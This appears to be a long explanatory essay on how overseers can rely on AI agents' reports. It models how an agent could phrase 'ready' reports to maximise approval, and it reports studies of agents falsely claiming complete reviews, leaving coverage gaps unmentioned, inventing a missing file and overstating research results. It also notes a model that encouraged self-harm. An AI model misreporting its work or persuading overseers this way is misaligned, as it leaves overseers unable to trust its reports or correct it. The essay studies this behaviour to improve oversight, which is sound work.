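|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| A 150-token summary by Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| The summary and all 100 examples | 50% |

The difference between 40% and 43% is within the margin of error, so the short summary helped about as much as all the examples. Adding the summary to the examples raised accuracy by 10 points. Yet the summary came from the same examples, so apart from Opus's general knowledge of languages, it contained nothing an ideal reader couldn't have worked out from them. The gain therefore shows more clearly than the first comparison that Gemma was far from an ideal reader.

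Gemma also did better with Opus's summary than with the complete and correct rulebook. It still did better with the summary when the researchers cut the rulebook down to the rules the summary included, so the gain came from rephrasing the rules and not from omitting rare ones that might have confused it. This is reassuring for oversight, because a rare exception may be what the overseer needs to know.

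Extra length hurt Gemma's accuracy when it had to translate, but not when it only had to judge whether a translation was correct. Translation accuracy peaked with summaries of 150 tokens from Opus and 200 from two other Claude models, then fell by 4 to 8 percentage points as summaries grew longer. Judging accuracy rose with length to 77% and levelled off at around 300 tokens. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, couldn't use the summaries to translate at all, but it judged translations correctly 64% of the time with a 150-token summary by Opus, compared with 51% with the glossary alone.

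An overseer's work is closer to judging than to producing, so a somewhat longer report may do little harm. But even the longer summaries were far shorter than an agent's log, and the readers were small language models rather than people.

How much a summary helped depended heavily on which model wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly when given the examples, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did, so a model can evidently be good at a task without being good at explaining it. When the researchers gave half the examples a wrong word order, Opus often declined to state a rule about word order, while Sonnet still stated one. In one case, Sonnet stated the wrong order and hinted at the conflicting evidence only by calling the order flexible.

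### Taking silence for an all-clear

A report can also mislead by not mentioning danger. Suppose a report mentions danger only if the writer notices it, and the writer misses 40% of dangers but never raises a false alarm. The overseer faces Decision 2, except that continuing dangerous work now causes a loss of 50. As before, the prior chance of danger is 10%, and stopping safe work causes a loss of 1.

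The report contains no warning for any of the safe work or for 40% of the dangerous work, so the probability of seeing no warning is 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94. The probability of danger is then 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%. That is less than half the prior, but continuing makes sense only below about 2%. A calibrated reader therefore stops the work whatever the report contains and has an expected loss of 0.9, the same as without a report. A reader who takes the lack of a warning as an all-clear continues and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 2.0, which is worse than the 0.9 they would have had with no report.

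| Share of dangers missed | Expected loss, calibrated reader | Expected loss, reader who trusts silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Trusting a report that mentions no danger does no harm as long as the writer misses fewer than 18% of dangers, because the calibrated reader would continue too. The limit was 90% with the original loss of 10, and it falls as the loss grows. The overseer therefore only needs to know whether the miss rate is below the limit, not the exact rate.

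Experience is a slow way to learn how often a writer misses dangers. Even if the writer misses 40% of them, there is a 42% chance that 20 reports in a row that mention no danger will all concern safe work. If it misses 10%, that chance is 80%, so such a run is only weak evidence that the writer is reliable. Testing the writer on 20 records with known dangers is quicker, because it would overlook about eight of them with a 40% miss rate and about two with a 10% rate.

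A few more words in the report can also solve the problem. Suppose the writer misses dangers only because it checks 60% of the work, chosen regardless of whether it is dangerous, and finds every danger there. If the report distinguishes "checked, no danger found" from "not checked", the overseer can continue in the first case and stop in the second. The only remaining loss is from stopping safe work that nobody checked, which is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The report's value to a calibrated reader rises from zero to 0.54. A reader who took silence to mean safety is also much less likely to go wrong, because the report now marks unchecked work as unchecked.

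### What people miss when they check an agent's work

The three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* show how people deal with such gaps. Each had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the children's price and made up an estimate, and only three of the six participants affected noticed.

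The second study compared three summaries of what the agent had done: a flowchart of its steps, a short explanation with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. The formats were used for different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can make a process look sensible while hiding a mistake in one of its steps.

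In the final study, the researchers built the list and links to the evidence into the agent's full trace, which shows its actions step by step. They compared this version with the ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with list and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

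The averages for each kind of judgement imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The most worrying result is that participants who missed errors were more confident with the new interface, since a confident overseer has less reason to check again. With so few participants, the effect on speed could be due to chance, and the effect on confidence only just reached statistical significance.

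The design of the list may have contributed to the false confidence. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a question mark meant the agent hadn't found enough information, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Separating the unknown from the contradicted is the kind of distinction that helped in the example of the silent report. But the researchers, who prepared the lists by hand, added a tick whenever the agent claimed success in its trace, even falsely. A tick therefore showed only what the agent believed, but people could easily take it as proof that somebody had checked.

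Participants often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they trusted the agent to have searched everywhere it should, because they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

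## Reports written by the agent whose work is being judged

Unlike the summarisers in the earlier tests, an agent reporting on its own work may have a stake in the reader's decision, because its training probably rewarded work that won approval. The word "ready" in such a report can be very informative or not informative at all, depending on when the agent uses it.

### Winning approval from an ideal reader

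In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how far a writer can sway a reader who knows exactly what the writer is doing. The writer commits to a rule for turning the state of the world into a message, which amounts to choosing an experiment. Because the reader knows the rule, the beliefs they form from the message are calibrated.

In Decision 1, the overseer approves only if the chance of a problem is at most 20%. The prior chance is 30%, so without a report the overseer sends everything back. Now let the agent write either "ready" or "not ready", and assume it wants approval whatever the state of the work. It has no reason to write "not ready" about fine work. If it writes "ready" about a fraction $q$ of the work that has a problem, the chance of a problem behind "ready" is

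$$\frac{0.3q}{0.7+0.3q},$$

which is at most 20% as long as $q$ is at most 7/12.

| Problem work reported as "ready" | Work approved | Chance of a problem behind "ready" | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 in 12 | 77.5% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 7 in 12 | 87.5% | 20% | 0.7 |
| All | 0% | 30% | 0.7 |

The agent therefore does best by calling faulty work "ready" seven times in twelve, which wins approval 87.5% of the time, against 70% with an honest report. At that rate, the overseer is indifferent between approving and rejecting after "ready", and in the model it approves when indifferent. Its expected loss is 0.7, the same as with no report. The report still carries 0.25 bits about whether there is a problem, since "not ready" is always true and "ready" lowers the chance of a problem from 30% to 20%. But it has no value to the overseer, because the loss from approving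 faulty work exactly cancels the gain from approving fine work.

The agent couldn't win more approvals by wording its reports differently. Whatever rule it uses to write them, an ideal reader's estimates of the chance of a problem average out to the prior, 0.3. The overseer approves work only when that estimate is at most 0.2, and the estimate for the remaining work can't exceed 1. If the overseer approves a share $s$ of the work, the average estimate is therefore at most $0.2s+(1-s)$. This bound must be at least 0.3, so $s$ can't exceed 0.875.

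In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its full result to a judge. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, but the best investigation for the prosecutor leads the judge to convict 60% of all defendants.

Higher stakes reduce how often the agent can call faulty work "ready", but they don't make the report more valuable to the overseer. If approving faulty work caused a loss of 40 instead of 4, the agent could write "ready" about only 7 in 120 faulty pieces, and the overseer's expected loss would still be 0.7. A better track record doesn't make the report more valuable either. If only 15% of the work were faulty, the overseer would approve everything without a report. The agent would then do best to reveal nothing, and the overseer would bear an expected loss of 0.6 that an honest report would have removed.

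The overseer can do better by committing to a stricter standard in advance. If the overseer will approve work reported as "ready" only when the chance that it has a problem is at most 5%, the agent's best rule is to report about 12% of the problem work as "ready", and the expected loss falls to 0.15. But the overseer then has to measure how often the agent reports problem work as "ready" and refuse some work that would have been worth approving.

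### When nothing holds the writer to a rule

The agent may instead decide each time what to write, without penalty for any choice. Economists call this cheap talk. An agent with faulty work would always prefer to write "ready", so the overseer would learn nothing from the word. The overseer would then send everything back, and the agent would win fewer approvals than an honest one.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the two sides partly agree, the writer reports only a rough range, and the report can be more informative the closer their preferences are. For example, suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to spend review effort equal to the severity, the agent wants 0.1 less than that, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the effort spent and the effort it wants. The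 agent can then credibly use at most two words, "mild" for severities below 0.7 and "serious" for the rest. The overseer spends 0.35 in response to "mild" and 0.85 in response to "serious". When the severity is exactly 0.7, the agent wants 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If the efforts the two sides wanted differed by only 0.01, the agent could credibly use up to seven words.

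A third approach assumes that the writer can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed it in 1981, and Milgrom returned to it in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008). Suppose a test suite scores an agent's code from 1 to 5, and the agent can attach the score sheet to its report or leave it out. An agent with a 5 attaches it. A reader who knows this takes a missing sheet to mean 4 or less, so an agent with a 4 attaches it too, to avoid looking worse. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only agents with a 1 leave the sheet out.

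This works only if the reader knows that the evidence exists and is suspicious when the agent doesn't provide it. In Decision 1, suppose the agent can prove that its work is fine in only 80% of the cases where it is. When it offers no proof, the chance of a problem is 68%, so the overseer sends the work back. The expected loss, which comes from sending back fine work that the agent couldn't prove was fine, is 0.14, still far less than the 0.7 under persuasion.

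*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases between persuasion and cheap talk. The report follows the announced rule with some probability $x$. Otherwise the writer can send any message, and the reader can't tell which has happened. In Decision 1, all the unconstrained reports would be "ready", so problem work would get a "ready" with probability $xq+1-x$. The overseer approves work reported as "ready" as long as this probability is at most 7/12. An agent that follows its rule at least five times in twelve can adopt a stricter rule to make up for the unconstrained reports, and still win approval 87.5% of the time. If it follows the rule less often, the overseer sends everything back. An instruction to report honestly would be worth 0.7 to the overseer if the agent always followed it, but only 0.1 if the agent followed it half the time.

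### Which model fits an AI agent

An AI agent has something in common with each of these writers. It resembles the writer in *Bayesian Persuasion* because the same model usually writes many reports, so an overseer can measure how often it describes faulty work as ready. But nobody announces that rate, and it can change with a new version of the model, different instructions or a harder task.

A sentence such as "I read every file" is closer to cheap talk, because it takes no more effort to write when it is false. Saved test output is closer to evidence that the writer can withhold but not invent, as long as separate software saved it and somebody can open it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a case in between, where the writer can lie but is worse off the further the lie is from the truth. Penalties for false claims during training might work this way.

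The persuasion model is most useful to an overseer as a limit on what an agent can gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other communication game lets a writer gain more than one in which it is bound to a rule of its own choosing. The 87.5% approval rate is therefore a ceiling for any agent whose overseer reasons correctly about it. The ceiling doesn't hold if the overseer takes every "ready" at face value. An agent that always writes "ready" would then win approval every time, and the overseer's expected loss would be 1.2, compared with 0.7 with no report.

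### Rewarding the appearance of success

An agent can end up with such a rule without anybody, including the agent, intending to mislead. Training makes behavior that a grader scores well more common. If the grader reads only the report and accepts every "ready", an agent whose work is fine 70% of the time is rewarded for a share $0.7+0.3q$ of its attempts, which rises with $q$. Doing the work properly would also raise that share, but on a long task it takes much more effort than adding a confident sentence to the report.

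Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest two explanations for the false claims they measured, but tested neither. The first is that graders used in training rewarded attempts that looked successful, which is how OpenAI explained false claims by an earlier model, o3. The second is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks.

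Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define the problem without reference to intent. Let $\Phi$ be 1 if the material shows that the task succeeded and 0 if it shows that the task failed. "Upward deception" occurs when

$$\Phi(\text{report})>\Phi(\text{record}).$$

Researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle built in, such as a broken tool or a missing file. When a question was about a file that no tool could open, Kimi K2 failed to mention the problem in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, which did best on this kind of task, in 27.5%. Some agents invented a file and presented it as the one they had been unable to download. Changing the instructions helped only a little. The models date from 2025. The obstacles also left them no way to succeed honestly, so the results don't show how agents report on work they could have finished.

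### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues tested that in September 2026 with OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible reviews. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), deciding whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files) and checking 240 mathematical proofs. The material for each task fitted into every proprietary model's context window. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review and did not pressure them to claim success.

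The researchers compared each agent's report with the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs were incomplete. A judge model then sorted the incomplete runs into three groups. In 52.8% of them, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In 27.5%, it neither claimed this nor disclosed the gap, and in the remaining 19.6%, it disclosed the gap. The first two groups, 80.4% of incomplete runs, were misleading.

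| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of a complete review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
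| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Gemini refused the three code reviews, so its row covers only 40 runs, while the others cover 100 each. The rates of explicit false claims and of silence vary much more between models than their total does. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 either claimed a complete review or admitted the gap. An overseer who checked only for false statements would rate Grok as the most honest of the twelve models, although it misled in 76% of its incomplete runs.

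OpenAI had tried to reduce o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

These counts also show that a claim of completeness is weak evidence of a complete review. There were 409 false claims and 366 complete runs, so even if every complete run had included the claim, only 47% of the claims would have been true. If we treat an incomplete review as a problem in Decision 1, the chance of a problem after the claim is at least 53%, far above the 20% limit. In these tests, the claim could therefore win approval only from overseers who didn't know how often it was false.

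The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that left files unopened and didn't mention it missed 42.0%. Those that admitted it missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that somebody had to look again. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so some of the differences may come from the tasks. Reading the material clearly mattered, though, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they hadn't.

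Some agents read a defect and still certified the work. In the proof review, they restated a faulty step in its correct textbook form, so the error did not appear in their account. They then reported that they had checked the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the models recognised a familiar argument and did not check the version they were given.

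In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or banned the use of subagents, which are helper agents that each handle part of the task. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 57% to 33% of runs, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all reviews that were misleading still fell from 46% to about 31%. An overseer would therefore see fewer misleading reports, but an incomplete review would be even less likely to come with a warning.

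The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and don't measure how often agents mislead in everyday work.

### False claims in real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked the claims against the logs. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The developers had chosen to share logs from public projects, and the researchers could not settle every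 claim, so they don't present this percentage as the rate for the whole collection.

To see what kinds of false claims agents make, they used a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the mistake. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
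|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", although the changes had gone to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks reported when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component blamed for silence, with no test to isolate it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of an older version |

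Overstated success has three subtypes. The most common, at 32.4% of all claims, is calling work complete when a required part is missing. In another 20.9%, the agent promised behaviour that fails under a condition the promise covered. In 16.5%, it treated an intermediate result as proof that everything worked. For instance, an agent tested a plugin's start-up using a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

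Most of these agents had done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. The test result was true, but the tests would have passed whichever branch received the changes, and the developer cared about which one did. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should state which version it concerns, the conditions of the check and what remains unchecked. For the plugin, such a report would give the result with the stand-in and add that nobody had yet tested start-up in the real program.

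Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, which covers the agent's responses and actions but not the developer's own work. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of this was probably about the broken software and not the report. These figures exclude claims that nobody challenged, which could do more harm because people go on to rely on them.

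Other 2026 measurements of real use give different rates because they count different things. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. In another analysis, of 8,600 sessions partly from SWE-chat, a judge model found severe overselling in about 1.8% of sessions. Overselling counted as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production. Minor false claims are evidently common and severe ones much rarer, but an overseer with hundreds of sessions a week would still see several severe cases.

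### Checking reports against their logs

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims and compare each with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The baseline was the same model given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
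| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The percentages imply that the test set contained about 480 unfaithful claims, and that the detector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms.

About one claim in five in this test was unfaithful. If a more honest agent made only one unfaithful claim in twenty, a third of the detector's flags would be wrong at the same error rates. Some false alarms occurred because the detector required too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does, and the detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share some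 of the detector's errors, and they haven't tested whether its flags lead people to better decisions.

A detector like this could also supply feedback for training, but penalising only false claims would favour reports that claim very little. An agent could add "some parts may be incomplete" to every report, which would seldom be false but wouldn't help the overseer learn which parts were incomplete. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, and the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting.

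Graders need some such check, although confident language doesn't always mislead them. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict what an agent's tools would return and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. A judge model then gave it higher scores even though its accuracy hadn't improved. But in a different test, a fixed persuasive answer with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons with a real model's answers.

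### Overstated research results

Research is harder to check than file reviews, because no list of files shows what a complete job would look like. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method for training language models that worked as well as one humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

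Overstatement does more damage in research because real successes are rarer. Suppose an agent reports all of its successes and 30% of its failures as successes. Its reports of success are right 89% of the time if 70% of its work succeeds, as in the running example, but only 27% of the time if 10% succeeds.

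## Oversight schemes that rely on model-written digests

An overseer who has read a report can usually still open the record it summarizes. Reading the record takes time, so the overseer needs a rule for when to read it and a way to find out how often that rule is wrong. The same is true of schemes that put several layers of model-written text between the work and the human.

### When to open the record

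Suppose the overseer faces Decision 2, whether to let the agent continue, and reading a record adds a loss of 0.1. Reading every record leads to no mistakes, so the loss is 0.1 per piece of work. Relying on Report A alone has an expected loss of 0.2, because the overseer stops all the fixable work. The overseer can also read the record only when Report A's signal is "problem". This happens 30% of the time, so the average loss from reading is only 0.03.

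In general, the overseer should open the record after report $r$ if the expected reduction in loss is greater than the cost of reading, $k$:

$$\min_a\sum_\omega p(\omega\mid r)\,L(a,\omega)\;-\;\sum_x \Pr(x\mid r)\,\min_a\sum_\omega p(\omega\mid x)\,L(a,\omega)\;>\;k.$$

The first term is the expected loss from acting on the report alone, and the second is the expected loss from acting after also reading record $x$. In the running example, the record reveals the true state, so the second term is zero. If the report says "problem", stopping has an expected loss of 2/3, far more than the cost of reading. If it says "no problem", continuing has no expected loss, so there is no reason to read. More generally, if a report leaves the chance of danger at $q$, the better action has an expected loss equal to the smaller of $10q$ and $1-q$. The overseer should open the record when this loss exceeds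 the cost of reading, which happens when $q$ is between 1% and 90%.

The weak point is that the overseer's estimate of $q$ depends on the report. Suppose the writer puts "no problem" in a fraction $m$ of the dangerous cases, and the overseer still opens the record only after "problem". The average cost is then

$$0.1\,(0.3-0.1m)+10\,(0.1m)=0.03+0.99m.$$

Once the writer misses more than about 7% of dangers, this loss is above 0.1, and the overseer would do better to read every record. False alarms do far less harm. Even if the writer marked all the fine work as a "problem", the overseer would open those records, see that nothing was wrong and let the agent continue, for an extra loss of 0.07. Under this rule, the overseer makes a wrong decision exactly when the report gives no sign of a danger that is there.

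The agent's fruit-fly results, which it based on a single fly, were wrongly reassuring in this way. A quick look at part of the record can help, but it can also give false reassurance. Passi and Singh describe another task from the same laboratory, in which an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher could tell from a plot of two seconds of movement whether the analysis was on the right track. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible. An overseer should treat such a check as another report, which has its own rate of missed faults.

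Two systems that are right about equally often can require an overseer to read different amounts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How many records to audit

An overseer who opens the full record only when a report indicates a problem never learns how often "no problem" is wrong. To find out, the overseer can audit a random sample of reports, including those that indicate no problem. For each one, one person decides from the report, another decides from the record, and the overseer counts how often their decisions differ. Two people can disagree about the same text, so in some cases both should read the record, to measure how often decisions differ for reasons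 unrelated to the report.

Finding no flips doesn't mean that there are none. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ random cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warn against concluding from a small trial that a treatment is harmless. The approximation $3/n$, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three, is good for more than about 30 cases. The table assumes that a unit of loss is a day of someone's time, so reading one record takes a tenth of a day.

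| Cases audited, no flips found | Upper limit on the flip rate | Days of reading | Chance that the audit includes no case of a one-in-a-thousand danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 | 5% |

One flip among the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. The limits apply only to the kind of work and model version that the overseer audited, so the overseer needs to repeat the audit for a new model.

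A model could compare every report with its record while people check a sample of its verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) finds that, if the model's own cost is negligible, this saves money when a person reduces uncertainty more by checking one of the model's verdicts than by assessing a case directly. A model that makes the same mistakes as the report's writer would probably fail this test.

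### Rare and costly mistakes

A small random audit gives little information about rare disasters. In an earlier example, one piece of work in a thousand corrupted an organisation's backups, and letting the agent continue afterwards caused a loss of 10,000. Suppose a writer reports "sound" every time without checking the work. An audit of 300 random cases would have a 74% chance of finding no false reports. The resulting upper limit of 1% on the rate of false reports would be useless, because the overseer already knew that corruption affects only 0.1% of the work.

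The overseer needs to know what fraction of corrupted cases the writer misses. An audit of 3,000 random cases would include about three corrupted ones. If the writer reported all three, the upper limit on the miss rate would still be 63%. For that limit to fall below 10%, the audit would have to include 29 corrupted cases and the writer would have to report all of them. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 29,000 cases.

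Targeted sampling requires less reading because the overseer samples where corruption is likely. If all corruption happens in the 2% of tasks that touch the backup system, one in twenty of those tasks is affected, and 580 records should contain 29 corrupted cases. The overseer can read even less by planting the fault in 29 records. The overseer can then multiply the miss rate by the frequency of corruption and by the loss it causes. A miss rate of at most 10% gives an expected loss of at most 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1, compared with 10 for a writer who never reports corruption.

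The accuracy of this estimate depends on which tasks the audit targets. If corruption also happens in tasks that seem unrelated to backups, a sample limited to backup tasks will miss it, so part of the audit should still sample tasks at random. Planted faults may also be easier to notice than real ones.

Models can help find targets that nobody has thought of. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) describes "investigator agents" that her organisation, Transluce, trains to search for situations in which another model behaves badly. One such agent found a conversation in which a Qwen model encouraged a distressed user to self-harm. Schwettmann points out that this kind of search shows what can trigger the behaviour but not how often it would happen in real use, which has to come from data on real users or realistic simulations of them.

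### When the overseer can't judge the record either

An audit depends on the reader of the record reaching the right decision. If the work is beyond the overseer's expertise, they may make the same wrong decision from the report as from the record, and more auditing won't reveal the error.

One solution is to test the reports on cases where somebody already knows the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two sources of such cases for AI research. The first is tasks that are hard for a non-expert to judge but easy for an expert. The second is finished research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. These cases show whether a kind of report leads non-experts to the right decision, but they don't cover questions that no human has answered.

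Another solution is to replace the human's judgement with a test chosen in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make a model less prone to faults such as deception and flattery, and benchmark scores determined whether each attempt had worked. The overseer doesn't have to follow the agents' reasoning, but a benchmark score is itself a very short report about a model, and somebody still has to judge whether a better score means that the model will behave well in use.

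If neither solution is available, reading the record doesn't help this overseer, who must decide from the prior and whatever else they know. In Decision 2, that means stopping the work, with an expected loss of 0.9.

### Summarising books in layers

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example of oversight through summaries. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise novels. Software cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups until a single summary covered the whole book.

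At every level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which consisted of other summaries at all but the lowest level. This made the work affordable, since feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

An overseer reading the final summary can check whether it follows from the summaries just below it, and can trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage. They can't check whether something important is missing, because an omitted event leaves no statement to trace. A mistake can also look correct to someone who compares a summary with only the passage it covers. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model was given only that passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage, but the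 rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance.

The scheme therefore depends on everything the final reader needs looking important within a single passage or group of summaries. Wu and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of what happens ten chapters later. Love or resentment may build up through hints each too small to include in a chapter summary. As we saw earlier, the losses at each stage add up to the total loss, so checking every stage would be enough if each check measured what the final decision would lose. But the people checking judged whether each summary covered its input well in general, without knowing what would matter later.

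The results also suggest that information was lost between the lower-level summaries and the final ones. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the models' summaries. The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were on average clearly worse than human-written ones. In another test, a model answered questions about books and films from the summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 for overlap with the correct ones when it used the final summary, and 21.0 when it used the longer summaries one level down.

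Current models are much better and can read a whole novel at once, but the record of a large project can still be too long for them. The premise that each part can be summarized separately is as doubtful for agents' logs as for novels, since a harmless-looking edit may matter only because of another edit made a week later. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original text when judging higher-level summaries, but this was too complicated to build at the time. Access to the original would have let people at each level notice omissions, much as citations in hierarchical summaries let reviewers return to the original conversations.

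### Debate and the missing fact

Debate addresses omissions differently. A second model reads the same record and tries to convince the overseer that the first model's report is wrong. If the report leaves out a danger, the second model can win by pointing to the line in the record that shows it.

Suppose the first model's report omits 40% of dangers in Decision 2. An overseer who trusts it has an expected loss of 10 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If an opponent finds 90% of the omitted dangers, the expected loss falls to 0.04. But a similar model with much the same blind spots might find only 25% of them, which would leave an expected loss of 0.3.

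An opponent rewarded for winning may object to every reassuring report, whether or not anything is wrong. This does little harm if each objection points to a specific passage that the overseer can check quickly. If each check adds a loss of 0.01, checking every objection raises the average loss by about 0.01, to 0.05 with the better opponent. If the overseer had to read the entire record to settle each objection, the average loss would be about 0.09, hardly less than the 0.1 for reading every record without any debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism that checks can be short. If a debate can settle a yes-or-no question about $n$ bits of data, the judge needs to inspect only on the order of $\log n$ bits of what the debaters write.

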